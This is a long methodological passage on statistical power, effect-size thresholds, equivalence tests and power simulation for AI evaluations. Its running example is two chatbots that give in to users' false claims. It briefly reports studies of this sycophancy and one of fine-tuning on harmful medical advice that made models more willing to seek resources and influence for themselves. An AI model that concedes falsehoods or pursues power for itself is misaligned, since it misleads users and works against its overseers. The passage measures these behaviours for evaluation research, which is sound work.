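In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, William Lamberti tested whether AI models correct R programs more reliably when each review comment quotes the line it refers to. The study put its effort into repeats. Each of seven models attempted all 36 tasks 13 times with each of two kinds of feedback, giving 468 pairs of runs per model.

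Lamberti's original power calculation used a pilot of 42 pairs and treated pairs as independent. Based on that calculation, two repeats per task would be enough, and Lamberti chose 13 to be well above that. In the later analysis, the differences between the two kinds of feedback were often much the same in every repeat of a task. Across models and outcomes, the design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4. For the length of Claude Sonnet's answers it was 10.3, so the 468 pairs carried about as much information as 45 independent ones. Lamberti concludes that more tasks, rather than more repeats, would raise power.

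That is almost exactly true for one of the models, Qwen3-Coder. The intraclass correlation of its differences in correctness was 0.95, and the smallest difference the study could detect was 21 points. Unlimited repeats of each task would have barely changed that figure, but spreading the same 468 pairs over 468 tasks of the same kind would have reduced it to about 6 points.

The conclusion is too strong for Llama 3.1. Its intraclass correlation was only 0.11, and unlimited repeats would have lowered its minimum detectable effect from 6.8 points to about 5.3, while doubling the number of tasks would have lowered it to 4.8. By the formula for R*, 13 repeats are optimal if a task costs as much as 21 pairs of runs for Llama 3.1, or roughly 3,000 pairs for Qwen3-Coder.

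A program generated the tasks from templates, so generating more would have been easy, but they would have closely resembled the existing ones. Only 26 of the 129 review comments in the 36 tasks had distinct wording. Lamberti therefore limits the conclusions to tasks that these templates can produce. Adding more tasks from the same templates would make those conclusions more precise but not broader.

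### When more scenarios do not help

The benefit of adding scenarios can also be limited. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 benchmarks of AI agents. Each agent combines a model with a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions. The paper measured reliability as the share of the variance in scores that reflects true differences, from 0 to 1. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of models regardless of scaffold.

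Adding more tasks is limited in the same way as repeating conversations. Some models do better with one scaffold than with another, and the resulting variance shrinks only with the number of scaffolds. Even infinitely many tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by less than 0.1. The team can compare A and B without this problem because they are systems with fixed prompts. To claim that one underlying model gives in less often than the other under any reasonable prompt, the team would have to spend part of the budget on testing more prompts.

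The fixed-budget proof has a counterpart for tasks within benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues show that a fixed number of tasks ranks models more reliably when the tasks come from more benchmarks, provided that models' relative strengths differ between benchmarks. In their projections for rankings across diverse tasks, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. A team that can test 200 false claims and wants to draw conclusions about false claims in general should therefore take them from many subjects, even if 200 medical ones would be easier to write.

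## Choosing the smallest effect of interest

Most of the sample sizes so far are for detecting a difference of 10 points, which is the true difference between A and B. A real team doesn't know the true difference when it plans a benchmark, so it's usually best to plan for the smallest effect of interest, meaning the smallest difference that would change someone's decision.

Suppose a company runs a chatbot on B and wants to replace it with A, which is cheaper. Users insist on a false claim in about 100,000 conversations a month. Support staff handle the cases where the chatbot gives in, and they can take on 2,000 more a month. That is 2% of those conversations, so the company has a reason to keep B if A's rate of giving in is more than 2 percentage points higher. Given the variances of A and B, detecting a 2-point difference with 80% power takes 5,495 scenarios with one conversation per cell,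 and at least 785 however many conversations each cell has. For a 10-point difference, the corresponding figures were 220 and 32.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also advises planning for the smallest effect that would change the engineering decision. The company should set its threshold at 2 points before it sees any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick a number that favours the cheaper system. Setting such a number seems feasible with guidance. In *Determining the Smallest Effect Size of Interest* (Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues, 2026), most of the 57 memory researchers who were given materials for the task could do it.

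### Expected, detectable and conventional effects

The expected effect is what the team thinks it will find. If the company plans for an expected increase of 10 points, it might run 70 scenarios with five conversations per cell. The benchmark would then have only about 20% power to detect an increase of 4 points, which is twice what the staff can handle. In the textbook chapter *Sample Size Justification*, the psychologist Daniël Lakens argues more generally that a study planned around the expected effect can be informative about that effect but provide little information about the smallest one that matters.

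The minimum detectable effect is a property of the design. In Smith and colleagues' study of AI agents influencing each other, it was 2 to 3 points for the pooled data but up to 10 points within one environment. For a single pair of models in a single-scenario environment, with 40 repeats and a correction for 216 tests, the design did not reach 80% power for any effect below 40 points. None of these figures depends on how much influence would be harmful.

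Conventional labels call a difference of 0.2 standard deviations small and 0.5 medium. They still affect how researchers choose or defend a threshold:

- *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) ignores differences of up to 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because 3 points is about 0.2 standard deviations.
- *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) defends a margin of 0.25 rating points by noting that it is stricter than a half-standard-deviation rule of thumb.

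Such labels work badly for failure rates. At A's rate of 30%, 0.2 standard deviations is about 9 points, or 9,000 extra failures a month for the company. At a rate of 1%, it is 2 points, which would triple the rate. The label can also change with the number of conversations. The 10-point difference between A and B is 0.19 standard deviations of the observed scenario differences at R = 1, but 0.5 with unlimited conversations, so repetition alone would change the label from small to medium. In another chapter, *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, Lakens recommends setting thresholds in raw units.

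### Why pilot results mislead

Planning for the difference seen in a pilot tends to leave the main study underpowered, even though it looks more objective than choosing a number. Suppose the team runs a pilot of A and B with 20 scenarios and five conversations per cell, where the true difference is 10 points and the standard error is 6.6. If the pilot estimate is one standard error too high, at 16.6 points, the sample-size formula gives 25 scenarios, which provide only 39% power to detect the true difference. If the estimate is one standard error too low, at 3.4 points, the formula gives about 610 scenarios, and the team may well drop the project.

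The studies that go ahead are therefore mostly those whose pilots overestimated the effect. *Sample Size Justification* calls this follow-up bias. Publication bias also favours overestimates if journals or company blogs mainly report significant results. For this pilot, only a difference above 13 points would be significant, and the average significant result would be about 17 points. A team that planned for 17 points would again have less than 40% power.

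The chapter describes two partial remedies. One is to correct the estimate for the selection. In an example with three groups, the required sample rises from 17 participants per group, if the published result is taken at face value, to 73 after a correction that assumes only significant results get published. The other, safeguard power, is to plan for the lower end of a 60% confidence interval around the estimate. For a pilot result of 17 points, the lower end would be just under 12, and the main study would have about 67% power, which is a clear improvement but still short of 80%.

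*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports an effect that appeared to shrink when it was measured again. Kaplan trained a model on subtly harmful medical advice and tested whether it became more willing to seek resources and influence for itself. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, the rate of acceptable answers on this one fell by about 18 points. Kaplan chose it for the main study partly because of that result, wrote new questions, and found a fall of 12 points. The first estimate had an interval from about 7 to 30 points, so the two results don't conflict, but some shrinkage is expected when a behaviour is chosen for its large effect.

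The team should still estimate ω² and the within-cell variances from a pilot, but it should choose the difference to plan for based on the decision the results will inform.

### Choosing a difference for a failure rate

The company got its 2 points by multiplying a rate by a volume, which assumes that a point on the benchmark equals a point in deployment. If real users give up sooner than simulated ones, both systems might give in only a quarter as often in deployment. An increase of 2 points in deployment would then correspond to 8 points on the benchmark, and detecting that at R = 1 takes 344 scenarios instead of 5,495. But the company would need good evidence for the factor of four, because an overestimate would leave the benchmark underpowered. Counting failures also treats them all as equally bad, although giving in about a drug dose is much worse than giving in about the date of a film.

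A contract or policy sometimes sets the smallest effect of interest. If a contract allows the chatbot to give in at most 22% of the time and B's rate is 20%, the rate can rise by up to 2 points. But the company knows B's rate only from a benchmark. With 200 scenarios and five conversations in each, the estimate has a standard error of 1.8 points, almost as large as the 2-point margin. The limit may also have been arbitrary. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) mentions that rules for drug development often treat differences of up to 20% as clinically irrelevant. A fifth of B's rate would be 4 points, or 4,000 extra failures a month.

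Some thresholds define what counts as a failure in one conversation, but not how many more failures would be too many. For example, Bogavelli and colleagues set the pass mark for each voice-agent metric at the point where performance becomes acceptable.

A more flexible way to choose the smallest effect of interest is to compare costs and benefits in money. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* uses the example of a treatment that costs $20 a year and prevents eye irritation, which people would pay about $40 a day to avoid. The treatment has to prevent at least half a day of irritation a year to be worth the cost. Suppose A would save the company $6,000 a month, switching costs $12,000, and the company expects to keep A for a year. The net saving is $5,000 a month. If each failure costs $2 to handle, 2,500 extra failures a month would cancel that saving, so the smallest effect of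 interest is 2.5 points. If a better model replaces A after three months, the figure falls to 1 point. The cost of a failure is even harder to estimate than how long the company will keep A, because much of the harm falls on users who leave the conversation believing something false.

Running B twice is a valuable check on the benchmark, but the difference between the two runs is a poor choice for the smallest effect of interest, because it reflects the benchmark's precision and not what matters to the company. With 200 scenarios, two runs of B usually differ by less than 3 points at five conversations per cell and by less than 1 point at 50, although the staff's capacity is the same. The difference between two runs of B also understates the noise in a comparison of two different systems, because ω² is zero when both runs use the same system.

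Justifying the smallest effect of interest by comparing it with larger differences elsewhere has a similar weakness. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) treats a 5-point difference as negligible because the gap to the next tier of models is 30 to 48 points, and also reports results for 3 and 7 points. The extra checks help, but the gap between tiers doesn't show whether a user of the top models would mind a 5-point difference.

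### Percentage points and odds ratios

The odds of a behaviour are p / (1 − p), and an odds ratio divides one system's odds by the other's. Analysts often report odds ratios because logistic regression produces them. They can rank effects differently from percentage points:

| Change in failure rate | Percentage points | Odds ratio | Extra failures per 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 30% | 10 | 1.7 | 10,000 |
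| 1% to 3% | 2 | 3.1 | 2,000 |
| 0.4% to 0.9% | 0.5 | 2.3 | 500 |

The first change has the smallest odds ratio of the three but causes by far the most failures. A company that must deal with each failure should plan in percentage points. Someone investigating whether an update damaged a model's safety training may care more about the second change, since a tripling from a low level suggests something went wrong.

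Detecting a small absolute change takes many replies, even when the odds ratio is large. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% with 80% power takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model, and more if several replies share a question.

### When the sample is unaffordable

At $20 per scenario and $0.50 per pair of conversations, the cheapest design with 80% power to detect a 2-point effect has about 1,100 scenarios with 15 conversations per cell. It costs about $30,000, which may be more than the company hopes to save.

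The company doesn't need to run enough scenarios for that precision at the start, because the true difference may be much larger than 2 points. A minimum-effect test checks whether a difference exceeds the smallest effect of interest, rather than zero. If A truly gives in 10 points more often than B, the company needs 108 scenarios with five conversations per cell to show that the difference exceeds 2 points, compared with 70 to show that it exceeds zero. It could start with about 100 scenarios and add more only if the result is unclear. It would have to plan these interim analyses in advance and use a stricter significance level for each, since repeated testing at 5% produces extra false positives.

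Riesthuis warns in *Simulation-Based Power Analyses for the Smallest Effect Size of Interest* that a study planned for the smallest effect can still be inconclusive. If the smallest effect of interest is 2 points and the true difference is exactly that, a larger sample will show that the difference isn't zero, but no sample size can reliably show whether it is above or below 2 points.

The company could also limit its claim to a fixed set of scenarios, which makes sense if the set contains the incidents it most wants to avoid. Detecting a 2-point difference would then take 4,710 conversations per system, and the conversations would cost about $2,400. If only an increase in failures would matter, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 21% fewer scenarios than a two-sided test but produces twice as many false alarms about A.

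A trial with real users would avoid the need to write scenarios. If each user brings a different false claim and the rates are the same as on the benchmark, about 7,300 conversations with each system would be enough. That is well within the company's monthly volume, but someone would have to score them, and the users assigned to A would experience the extra failures.

If none of this is possible, the company may still have to decide. With 200 scenarios and five conversations per cell, the minimum detectable effect is 5.9 points, and power to detect 2 points is only about 16%. But if A is 2 points worse, B will still come out ahead on the benchmark about 83% of the time. *Sample Size Justification* argues that small studies in general can be useful in this way, because when someone will decide with or without data, even limited data reduce the chance of a wrong choice. The company should report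 the confidence interval and the minimum detectable effect, and should not treat a nonsignificant result as permission to switch.

Lakens suggests that researchers with no theoretical or practical grounds for a threshold use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. This is reasonable in basic research, though Lakens adds that it can't show that an effect is meaningless for everyone. The approach would be wrong here because the company has practical grounds for a threshold, and its staff can't handle 5,900 more cases just because the budget is small.

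### Testing whether a difference is small enough to ignore

Sometimes the aim is to show that two systems hardly differ, for instance when a cheaper version replaces an expensive one. A nonsignificant difference doesn't show this. Lakens found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that claim on nonsignificance alone.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The team sets bounds in advance, say ±5 points, and starts from the assumption that the true difference lies outside them. It then tests at the 5% level whether it can reject a difference of −5 points or lower, and separately one of +5 or higher. If it can reject both, it concludes that the difference lies within the bounds. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5. Combined with an ordinary test against zero, there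 are four possible conclusions:

| Scenarios × conversations per cell | Observed difference | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 × 5 | 1 | −2.5 to 4.5 | Equivalent, no difference detected |
| 200 × 5 | 3 | −0.5 to 6.5 | Undetermined |
| 200 × 5 | 10 | 6.5 to 13.5 | Different, not equivalent |
| 1,000 × 5 | 3 | 1.5 to 4.5 | Different, but within the bounds |

Planning an equivalence test requires an assumption about the true difference, usually that it is zero. The estimate can then miss on either side. For 80% power, the 20% chance of failure has to be split into 10% at each bound, which changes the 0.84 in the sample-size formula to 1.28. The test against each bound is one-sided, so 1.96 becomes 1.645. With bounds of ±5 points and five conversations per cell,

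N = (1.645 + 1.28)² × (0.04 + 0.24/5) / 0.05²

which gives 302 scenarios. Detecting a 5-point difference with an ordinary test would take 277.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), a toolkit for checking that compressed models perform as well as the originals, uses 0.84 in this formula and therefore underestimates the number of items needed. For A and B, it would give 218 scenarios, with actual power of about 60%. The paper is right that the requirement grows without limit as the true difference approaches the bounds. If the true difference is 2 points, the design with 302 scenarios has about 54% power, and 80% power requires 605 scenarios.

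Equivalence also applies only to the average rate. If ω² is 0.04, two systems with the same average rate would still differ by more than 20 points in about a third of scenarios.

Equivalence tests are more useful with very large samples, because an ordinary test will then detect trivial differences. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests what models can report about their own computation, has more than 11,000 paired trials. It reports the tightest equivalence margin that the data support, rather than fixing one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does the same and calls the results "exclusion bounds". These bounds rule out larger effects, but researchers need more than the data to judge whether the remaining ones are negligible.

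### Bounds and null tests in a study of drift

Kaplan's two studies of language models show the difference between setting bounds before and after seeing the data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) tested methods that make models cheaper to run. Before the main run, Kaplan chose 0.3 points on a 7-point quality scale as the smallest difference of practical interest. Storing a model's weights at 4-bit instead of 16-bit precision passed the test against this bound. The bound partly reflected the precision of the pilots, but it was also smaller than any effect the judge model had flagged as noticeable.

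The October 2026 study of disposition drift adapted this method to behaviour. Its test of self-interest has 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, and every version of a model answers each paraphrase twice. Kaplan treats the questions, not the 180 paraphrases, as the independent units.

Comparing two sets of answers from the same version is a null test, because the true difference is zero. Across 40 versions and settings, the two sets typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval excluded zero in two cases, as many as expected by chance, so the analysis gives about the right number of false positives. Kaplan separately checked its sensitivity by training models on known shares of harmful medical advice.

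For comparisons without detectable drift, Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval and compares it with ±5 points. The experiments were planned with ±5 points as the threshold for "no effect", but Kaplan acknowledges that the bounds were not fixed before the measurements, so they are also exclusion bounds.

| Comparison on self-interest | Drift (points) | 90% interval | Within ±5 |
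|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on: 75% harmful advice vs correct advice | −1.2 | −2.9 to 0.9 | Yes |
| Qwen, reasoning off: 25% harmful advice vs correct advice | −4.7 | −9.2 to 0.3 | No |
| Llama: correct advice vs no extra training | −2.2 | −8.6 to 4.2 | No |

The last two results are undetermined, although a reader who saw only that they were nonsignificant might take them as evidence of no drift. The interval for the first result understates the uncertainty because it leaves out variation between servers. The two versions ran on different servers, and the unmodified model's results varied by up to about 3 points from one server to another.

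The first result also applies only to the system and settings tested. When Kaplan switched off the step-by-step reasoning this model normally does before answering, the version trained on 75% harmful advice gave acceptable answers 30 percentage points less often than the version trained on correct advice.

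## Estimating power by simulation

The power formulas assume that the measured difference between A and B is roughly normally distributed and that every cell has the same number of conversations. When either assumption fails, a team can estimate power by simulation instead.

### When the formulas fall short

The formula is least accurate for rare behaviours. Suppose A always behaves dangerously in 2% of scenarios and never in the rest, B never does, and the team runs 100 scenarios. The formula gives a power of 30%, but the exact power of a t-test on the scenario differences is 14%. The t-test result is significant only if at least four of the 100 scenarios trigger the behaviour, and the expected number is two. McNemar's exact test, which uses only the scenarios where one system fails and the other doesn't, needs at least six, so its power is 1.5%.

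Having few scenarios is a milder problem. With 20 scenarios and ten conversations per cell, allowing for a t-test lowers the formula's power estimate from 42% to 39%. The 39% still assumes that the differences between scenarios follow a bell curve. For A and B, many differences are close to zero and a few are very large, so the true power could be somewhat higher or lower.

Cells can also be unequal by design. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) studied when simulated users treat a chatbot as having a mind. Its 14 types of user, six versions of the assistant and 100 scenarios give 8,400 combinations. Each pair of models ran a random 1,800 of them, so most combinations were empty for any given pair. A simulation can use the actual list of sampled combinations, unlike a formula that assumes equal cells.

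The simulation handles nested levels in a similar way. If the team has between two and ten characters insist on each false claim, the simulation draws a pair of rates for the claim, shifts them a little for each character, and then draws the conversations from the shifted rates. The test still treats the claim as the independent unit.

Simulation can also account for decisions that depend on the data. A team that tests at the 5% level, doubles its scenarios if the result is unclear and tests again at 5% has a false positive rate of 8.3%. That rate can be calculated with a known formula, which most real stopping rules lack. If the team uses a tool like Pilditch's, which stops repeating a scenario once the estimate for that scenario is precise enough, the simulation has to apply the same rule to the artificial conversations.

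### The procedure

The team first fixes the claim, the true difference to detect, the test and the significance level. Here the claim is about scenarios of this kind in general, the difference is 10 points, and the test is a two-sided t-test at the 5% level on the difference between A and B in each scenario. The simulation then runs as follows:

```
for each design (N, R):
    detections = 0
    repeat 10,000 times:
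        for each of N new scenarios:
            draw linked true rates pA and pB
            yA = concessions by A in R conversations at rate pA
            yB = concessions by B in R conversations at rate pB
            d  = yA/R - yB/R
        run the planned test on the N values of d
        if p < 0.05 and the mean of d is above zero:
            detections = detections + 1
    power(N, R) = detections / 10,000
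```

The condition on the mean excludes significant results in the wrong direction. These results are rare at reasonable sample sizes, but they should not count as detections.

The true rates can come from beta distributions, which describe quantities between 0 and 1 and can take many shapes. Beta(a, b) has mean μ = a / (a + b) and variance μ(1 − μ) / (a + b + 1). For A, Beta(0.4, 0.933) gives a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.21 / 2.333 = 0.09. For B, Beta(0.6, 2.4) gives a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.16 / 4 = 0.04. A then gives in less than 1% of the time in about 15% of scenarios and more than 90% of the time in about 5%.

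The team draws the two rates together so that scenarios that are hard for A tend to be hard for B. It generates two standard normal numbers with a correlation of 0.79, one for each system, converts each to a percentile, and takes the rate at that percentile of the system's beta distribution. The conversion weakens the correlation slightly, so the normal numbers need a correlation above the target of 0.75. The team can confirm that 0.79 is right by drawing 100,000 pairs of rates and checking that their correlation is about 0.75.

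Running the loop over a grid of designs estimates the power of each one. The figures below come from the normal-approximation formula, not from a simulation. Simulated values should be close to them with 100 or 200 scenarios but may differ by several percentage points with 20.

| Scenarios | 1 conversation per cell | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13% | 33% | 42% | 56% |
| 50 | 27% | 66% | 80% | 92% |
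| 100 | 47% | 92% | 98% | >99% |
| 200 | 76% | >99% | >99% | >99% |

The team can calculate the cost of each design and choose the cheapest one that reaches 80% power. A coarse grid with 1,000 repetitions per design is enough to find the right region, but the final candidates should be run with 10,000.

Some software packages do part of this work. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that calculates power with a formula for two separate proportions and offers simulation as an alternative. For A and B at one conversation per cell, such a formula gives about 290 scenarios instead of 220, because it ignores the shared difficulty of the scenarios. The library's simulation takes as input the share of items whose outcomes are linked across models. Chandrahas describes this as a simplification that gives only indicative results. *How Many Samples Do We Need?* (Basile, Sarvazyan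 and González, 2026) presents another toolkit for designing evaluations with power in mind. For a design with repeated conversations, a team may still find it easier to write the short loop itself.

### Drawing rates from a logistic model

Many analysts prefer a logistic mixed model, which describes the log-odds of a behaviour and lets them vary between scenarios. For scenario i, it would be:

log-odds for A = −1.5 + uᵢ

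log-odds for B = −1.5 + uᵢ − 0.4 + vᵢ

Here uᵢ is the random intercept, which makes scenario i harder or easier for both systems, and vᵢ is the random slope, which makes the gap between the systems larger or smaller in that scenario. Both are normally distributed with mean zero. Standard deviations of about 2.3 for u and 1.4 for v, with a correlation of −0.77 between them, closely reproduce the averages and variances of A and B. In R notation, the model is `gave_in ~ system + (1 + system | scenario)`. Without the random slope, the last term is `(1 | scenario)`.

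The random slope corresponds to ω². A simulation that omits it assumes that the gap in log-odds is the same in every scenario, so it overstates generalisation power.

The coefficient for system, −0.4, is the difference in log-odds between the systems in a typical scenario, where u and v are zero and the rates are about 18% for A and 13% for B. The average difference is larger, at 10 points, because A gives in very often in a minority of scenarios, which raises its average. With 20 scenarios and unlimited conversations, a test of the coefficient would have about 25% power, compared with 61% for a test of the average rates (both figures are normal approximations). If B also averaged 30% but kept its smaller spread, its typical log-odds would be about −1.1, and the coefficient would be significant in a large enough study even though the systems give in equally often overall.

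A team that wants to compare average rates can still use the logistic model by averaging each system's predicted rates across scenarios and testing the difference between those averages. The simulation should include this step because it is part of the planned test.

### New scenarios or the same ones

The loop draws new scenarios in every repetition, so some artificial benchmarks contain unusually many scenarios where A does badly and others contain unusually few. The power estimated this way is generalisation power.

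If the team draws 20 pairs of rates once, before the loop, and repeats only the conversations, it estimates the power to detect the true difference in those 20 scenarios. Across sets of 20, that difference averages 10 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5. With 50 conversations per cell and a test suited to a fixed set, power would be about 49% for a set with a true difference of 3 points and above 99% for one with a difference of 10. This calculation is right for a developer with a fixed list of incidents, but for a claim about other scenarios, the estimate would depend too much on which 20 pairs the team happened to draw.

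It is better to estimate the true variances and draw scenarios from a distribution that has them than to draw scenarios from the pilot and treat its observed rates as the true ones. Drawing from the pilot preserves the odd shapes of real data, but rates observed over a few conversations vary more than true rates, so the simulation would greatly understate power.

### Checking the simulation

A simulation can be wrong without looking wrong, so it needs several checks before anyone relies on it.

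When the true difference is zero, a valid test should be significant in about 5% of repetitions, counting both directions. To check this, the team can draw both systems' rates from Beta(0.4, 0.933), with a correlation of 0.78 so that ω² stays at 0.04. It should not give both systems the same rate in every scenario, because that would set ω² to zero. Even a pooled analysis would then pass, with a false positive rate of about 1% instead of 40% for 20 scenarios and 50 conversations per cell.

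**A huge difference.** Power should approach 100% as the difference grows. This catches tests that can never reject:

- Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, tested whether AI agents treat job applicants, borrowers and patients differently depending on their names. One of their measures is the gap between the highest and lowest of six scores for the same profile. Shuffling the six names can't change that gap, so a shuffling test based on it would give a p-value of 1 however biased the agent was. They used the gap between the six group averages instead.
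- A test that randomly flips the sign of each scenario's difference can't reach the 5% level with five scenarios, because its smallest two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 6.25%.
- The Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks, can't reach it with three runs in each of two conditions.

The standard deviation of the measured gap across repetitions should match the formula's standard error, which is 4.7 points for 20 scenarios with 50 conversations each. This check is more useful than comparing power, because the variance formula holds whatever the shape of the distribution and power is close to 100% in many designs. With 1,000 repetitions, the two values should agree to within roughly 0.2 points. A larger discrepancy usually comes from a programming error, such as reusing the same scenarios or forgetting to link the two rates.

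**Simulation error.** Estimated power is a proportion, so it has sampling error. At 80% power and 1,000 repetitions, its standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.3 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about ±2.5 points. With 10,000 repetitions, the margin is ±0.8 points. With 1,000 repetitions, an estimated false positive rate between 3.6% and 6.4% is compatible with a true rate of 5%. Small simulations can therefore miss real problems. For example, Chandrahas checked bootstrap intervals with 200 artificial data sets, too few to reliably distinguish the intended 95% coverage from 92%.

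**Uncertain variances.** The largest error in a power estimate often comes from the pilot's variance estimates. The table shows three designs that all have about 80% power if ω² is 0.04, and the power the formula gives for each if ω² is smaller or larger.

| Scenarios × conversations per cell | ω² = 0.02 | ω² = 0.04 | ω² = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 22 | 95% | 80% | 51% |
| 70 × 5 | 89% | 81% | 61% |
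| 220 × 1 | 83% | 80% | 73% |

The design with 40 scenarios depends most on the estimate of ω², because most of its uncertainty comes from the choice of scenarios. This gives a team with a small pilot a reason to prefer more scenarios, apart from any cost calculation. The team can also draw a new value of ω² in each repetition from the range the pilot allows. This gives the average power over that range, which is usually more realistic than the power at the best guess.

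### Choosing a test for few scenarios

The team has to choose the test before it simulates, and the choice matters a lot when there are few scenarios. The false positive rates below are for 20 scenarios with 50 conversations per cell, no average difference and ω² of 0.04. They come from formulas that treat the scenario differences as normally distributed.

| Analysis | False positives |
|---|---|
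| Mixed model without a random slope | about 50% |
| Pooled analysis | about 40% |
| Resampling whole scenarios | about 7% |
| Mixed model with a random slope, threshold 1.96 | about 6% |
| t-test on scenario differences | 5% |

The figures for mixed models are for the linear version, but the logistic version has the same weakness. The model without a random slope does even worse than pooling, because it removes the scenarios' shared difficulty but still leaves out the variation in the gap between systems. In 2013 Dale Barr and colleagues recommended including the random slopes that a design calls for. Here that means a slope for system, because each scenario is run with both systems.

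When cells are equal, a t-test on scenario differences gives the same answer as a linear mixed model with a random slope and has no convergence problems, so it is the sensible default for A and B. Mixed models are more useful when cells are unequal or there are several nested levels. With few scenarios, however, the software may estimate the slope's variance as zero, which puts the analysis back in the 50% row of the table. The plan should state what the analyst will do in that case, and the simulation should follow the same rule, because discarding the failed runs would bias the estimated power.

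Another option is the regression Yan and colleagues used, with a separate baseline for each scenario and standard errors clustered by scenario. It also allows the effect to differ between scenarios. This works well with their 100 scenarios, but with 20, uncorrected clustered standard errors tend to be too small.

### Resampling and rare outcomes

Resampling whole scenarios, also called the cluster bootstrap, is popular because it makes few assumptions. The analyst draws N scenarios with replacement, keeping all their conversations, recalculates the difference, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. With few scenarios, this interval is too narrow because the resampled scenarios vary less than new ones would and the method ignores the error in estimating the variance. For normally distributed differences, the false positive rate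 is about 7% with 20 scenarios, 10% with 10 and 15% with 5.

Simulations on more realistic data show a similar problem. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compared methods for evaluations with 15 to 100 items, using both artificial distributions and samples from large benchmarks. Bootstrap intervals had lower coverage than intended in almost every case, and for paired yes-or-no results, none reached the intended coverage even with 100 items. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items and reports no statistics below 15, a cutoff based only loosely on the simulations.

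For paired yes-or-no results, Arawjo recommends an interval by Bonett and Price, which adds one imaginary scenario to each of the two kinds of disagreement before calculating an ordinary interval. In the worst cases it was more reliable than a Bayesian method from Bowyer and colleagues, and it was much faster. For significance tests, the recommended test is the mid-p version of McNemar's test, which is less strict. In the earlier example of a dangerous behaviour in 2% of scenarios, this version needs the behaviour to appear in five scenarios instead of six to reach significance, which raises power from 1.5% to 5%. No test would give that design adequate power, since the behaviour appears in only two scenarios on average.

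These recommendations cover one conversation per cell. With several conversations per cell, each scenario contributes a difference between two proportions. Arawjo leaves validating methods for repeated runs to later work, so a team that runs repeats should check its chosen method in its own simulation.

### Hierarchical Bayesian models

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, instead provides software for fitting hierarchical Bayesian models, which combine the data with prior assumptions about how much scenarios, domains and systems are likely to vary. The estimate for a scenario with little data moves towards the average of similar scenarios, and it moves further when scenarios appear alike in the data. For A and B, such a model would have the same structure as the logistic model above, with prior distributions for the coefficients and for the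 standard deviations of u and v.

The approach has a clear advantage when a system always or never shows a behaviour in a scenario. A logistic regression with a separate baseline for each scenario can't estimate finite log-odds from such data, but the prior keeps the estimate within a plausible range. GAIA is an example in the UK AI Security Institute's announcement of *HiBayES*. Many of its tasks were either always or never solved, and a beta-binomial model, which allows extra variation in success rates, fitted the data better than an ordinary binomial one. According to the announcement, t-tests on averages also work poorly when domains have different numbers of items.

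*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared these Bayesian models with the cluster bootstrap. The Bayesian estimates were less biased on question-answering benchmarks. On an agentic benchmark, the Bayesian estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to which data were available. This stability is weaker evidence for the Bayesian models than it may seem, because a strong prior can make even wrong estimates stable.

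With five scenarios, the data contain so little information about ω² that the prior largely determines the width of the interval. A prior that favours small values would produce many false positives if the true value were 0.04. The team can measure the false positive rate as with any other test, by counting how often the 95% interval excludes zero when there is no difference. The main obstacle is computing time, because if one fit takes ten seconds, 1,000 artificial benchmarks take almost three hours for each design.

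I would expect the t-test and a well-specified Bayesian model to agree closely for A and B with 70 scenarios.

### What published simulations leave out

Four recent studies of language models report power simulations. As described, none of these simulations lets the main effect vary from scenario to scenario, so their power figures are upper limits for claims about new scenarios.

Morla and colleagues simulated the shuffling test that they ran. Their first simulation generated one call per cell, but the test used averages of two or three calls, so the simulation understated power by roughly half. The corrected figures give the power to detect a shift in one group's scores, with the shift measured in standard deviations of the noise between calls.

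| Profiles × calls per cell | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 × 2 | 33% | 77% |
| 24 × 2 | 66% | 98% |
| 12 × 3 | 48% | 92% |

After the correction, Morla and colleagues had to withdraw their explanation that effects appeared in hiring with 24 profiles because power became adequate at that number. Power for large effects was already close to 80% with 12 profiles.

For a shift of 0.5, they report 97% power with either 50 profiles and two calls each or 36 profiles and three calls each, and recommend the second. Their model has no term for a name mattering more in some profiles than in others, so power depends almost entirely on the total number of calls. If the variance of that interaction exceeded about a tenth of the noise variance, the 50-profile design would be more precise, even with slightly fewer calls. The corresponding ratio for A and B is a sixth.

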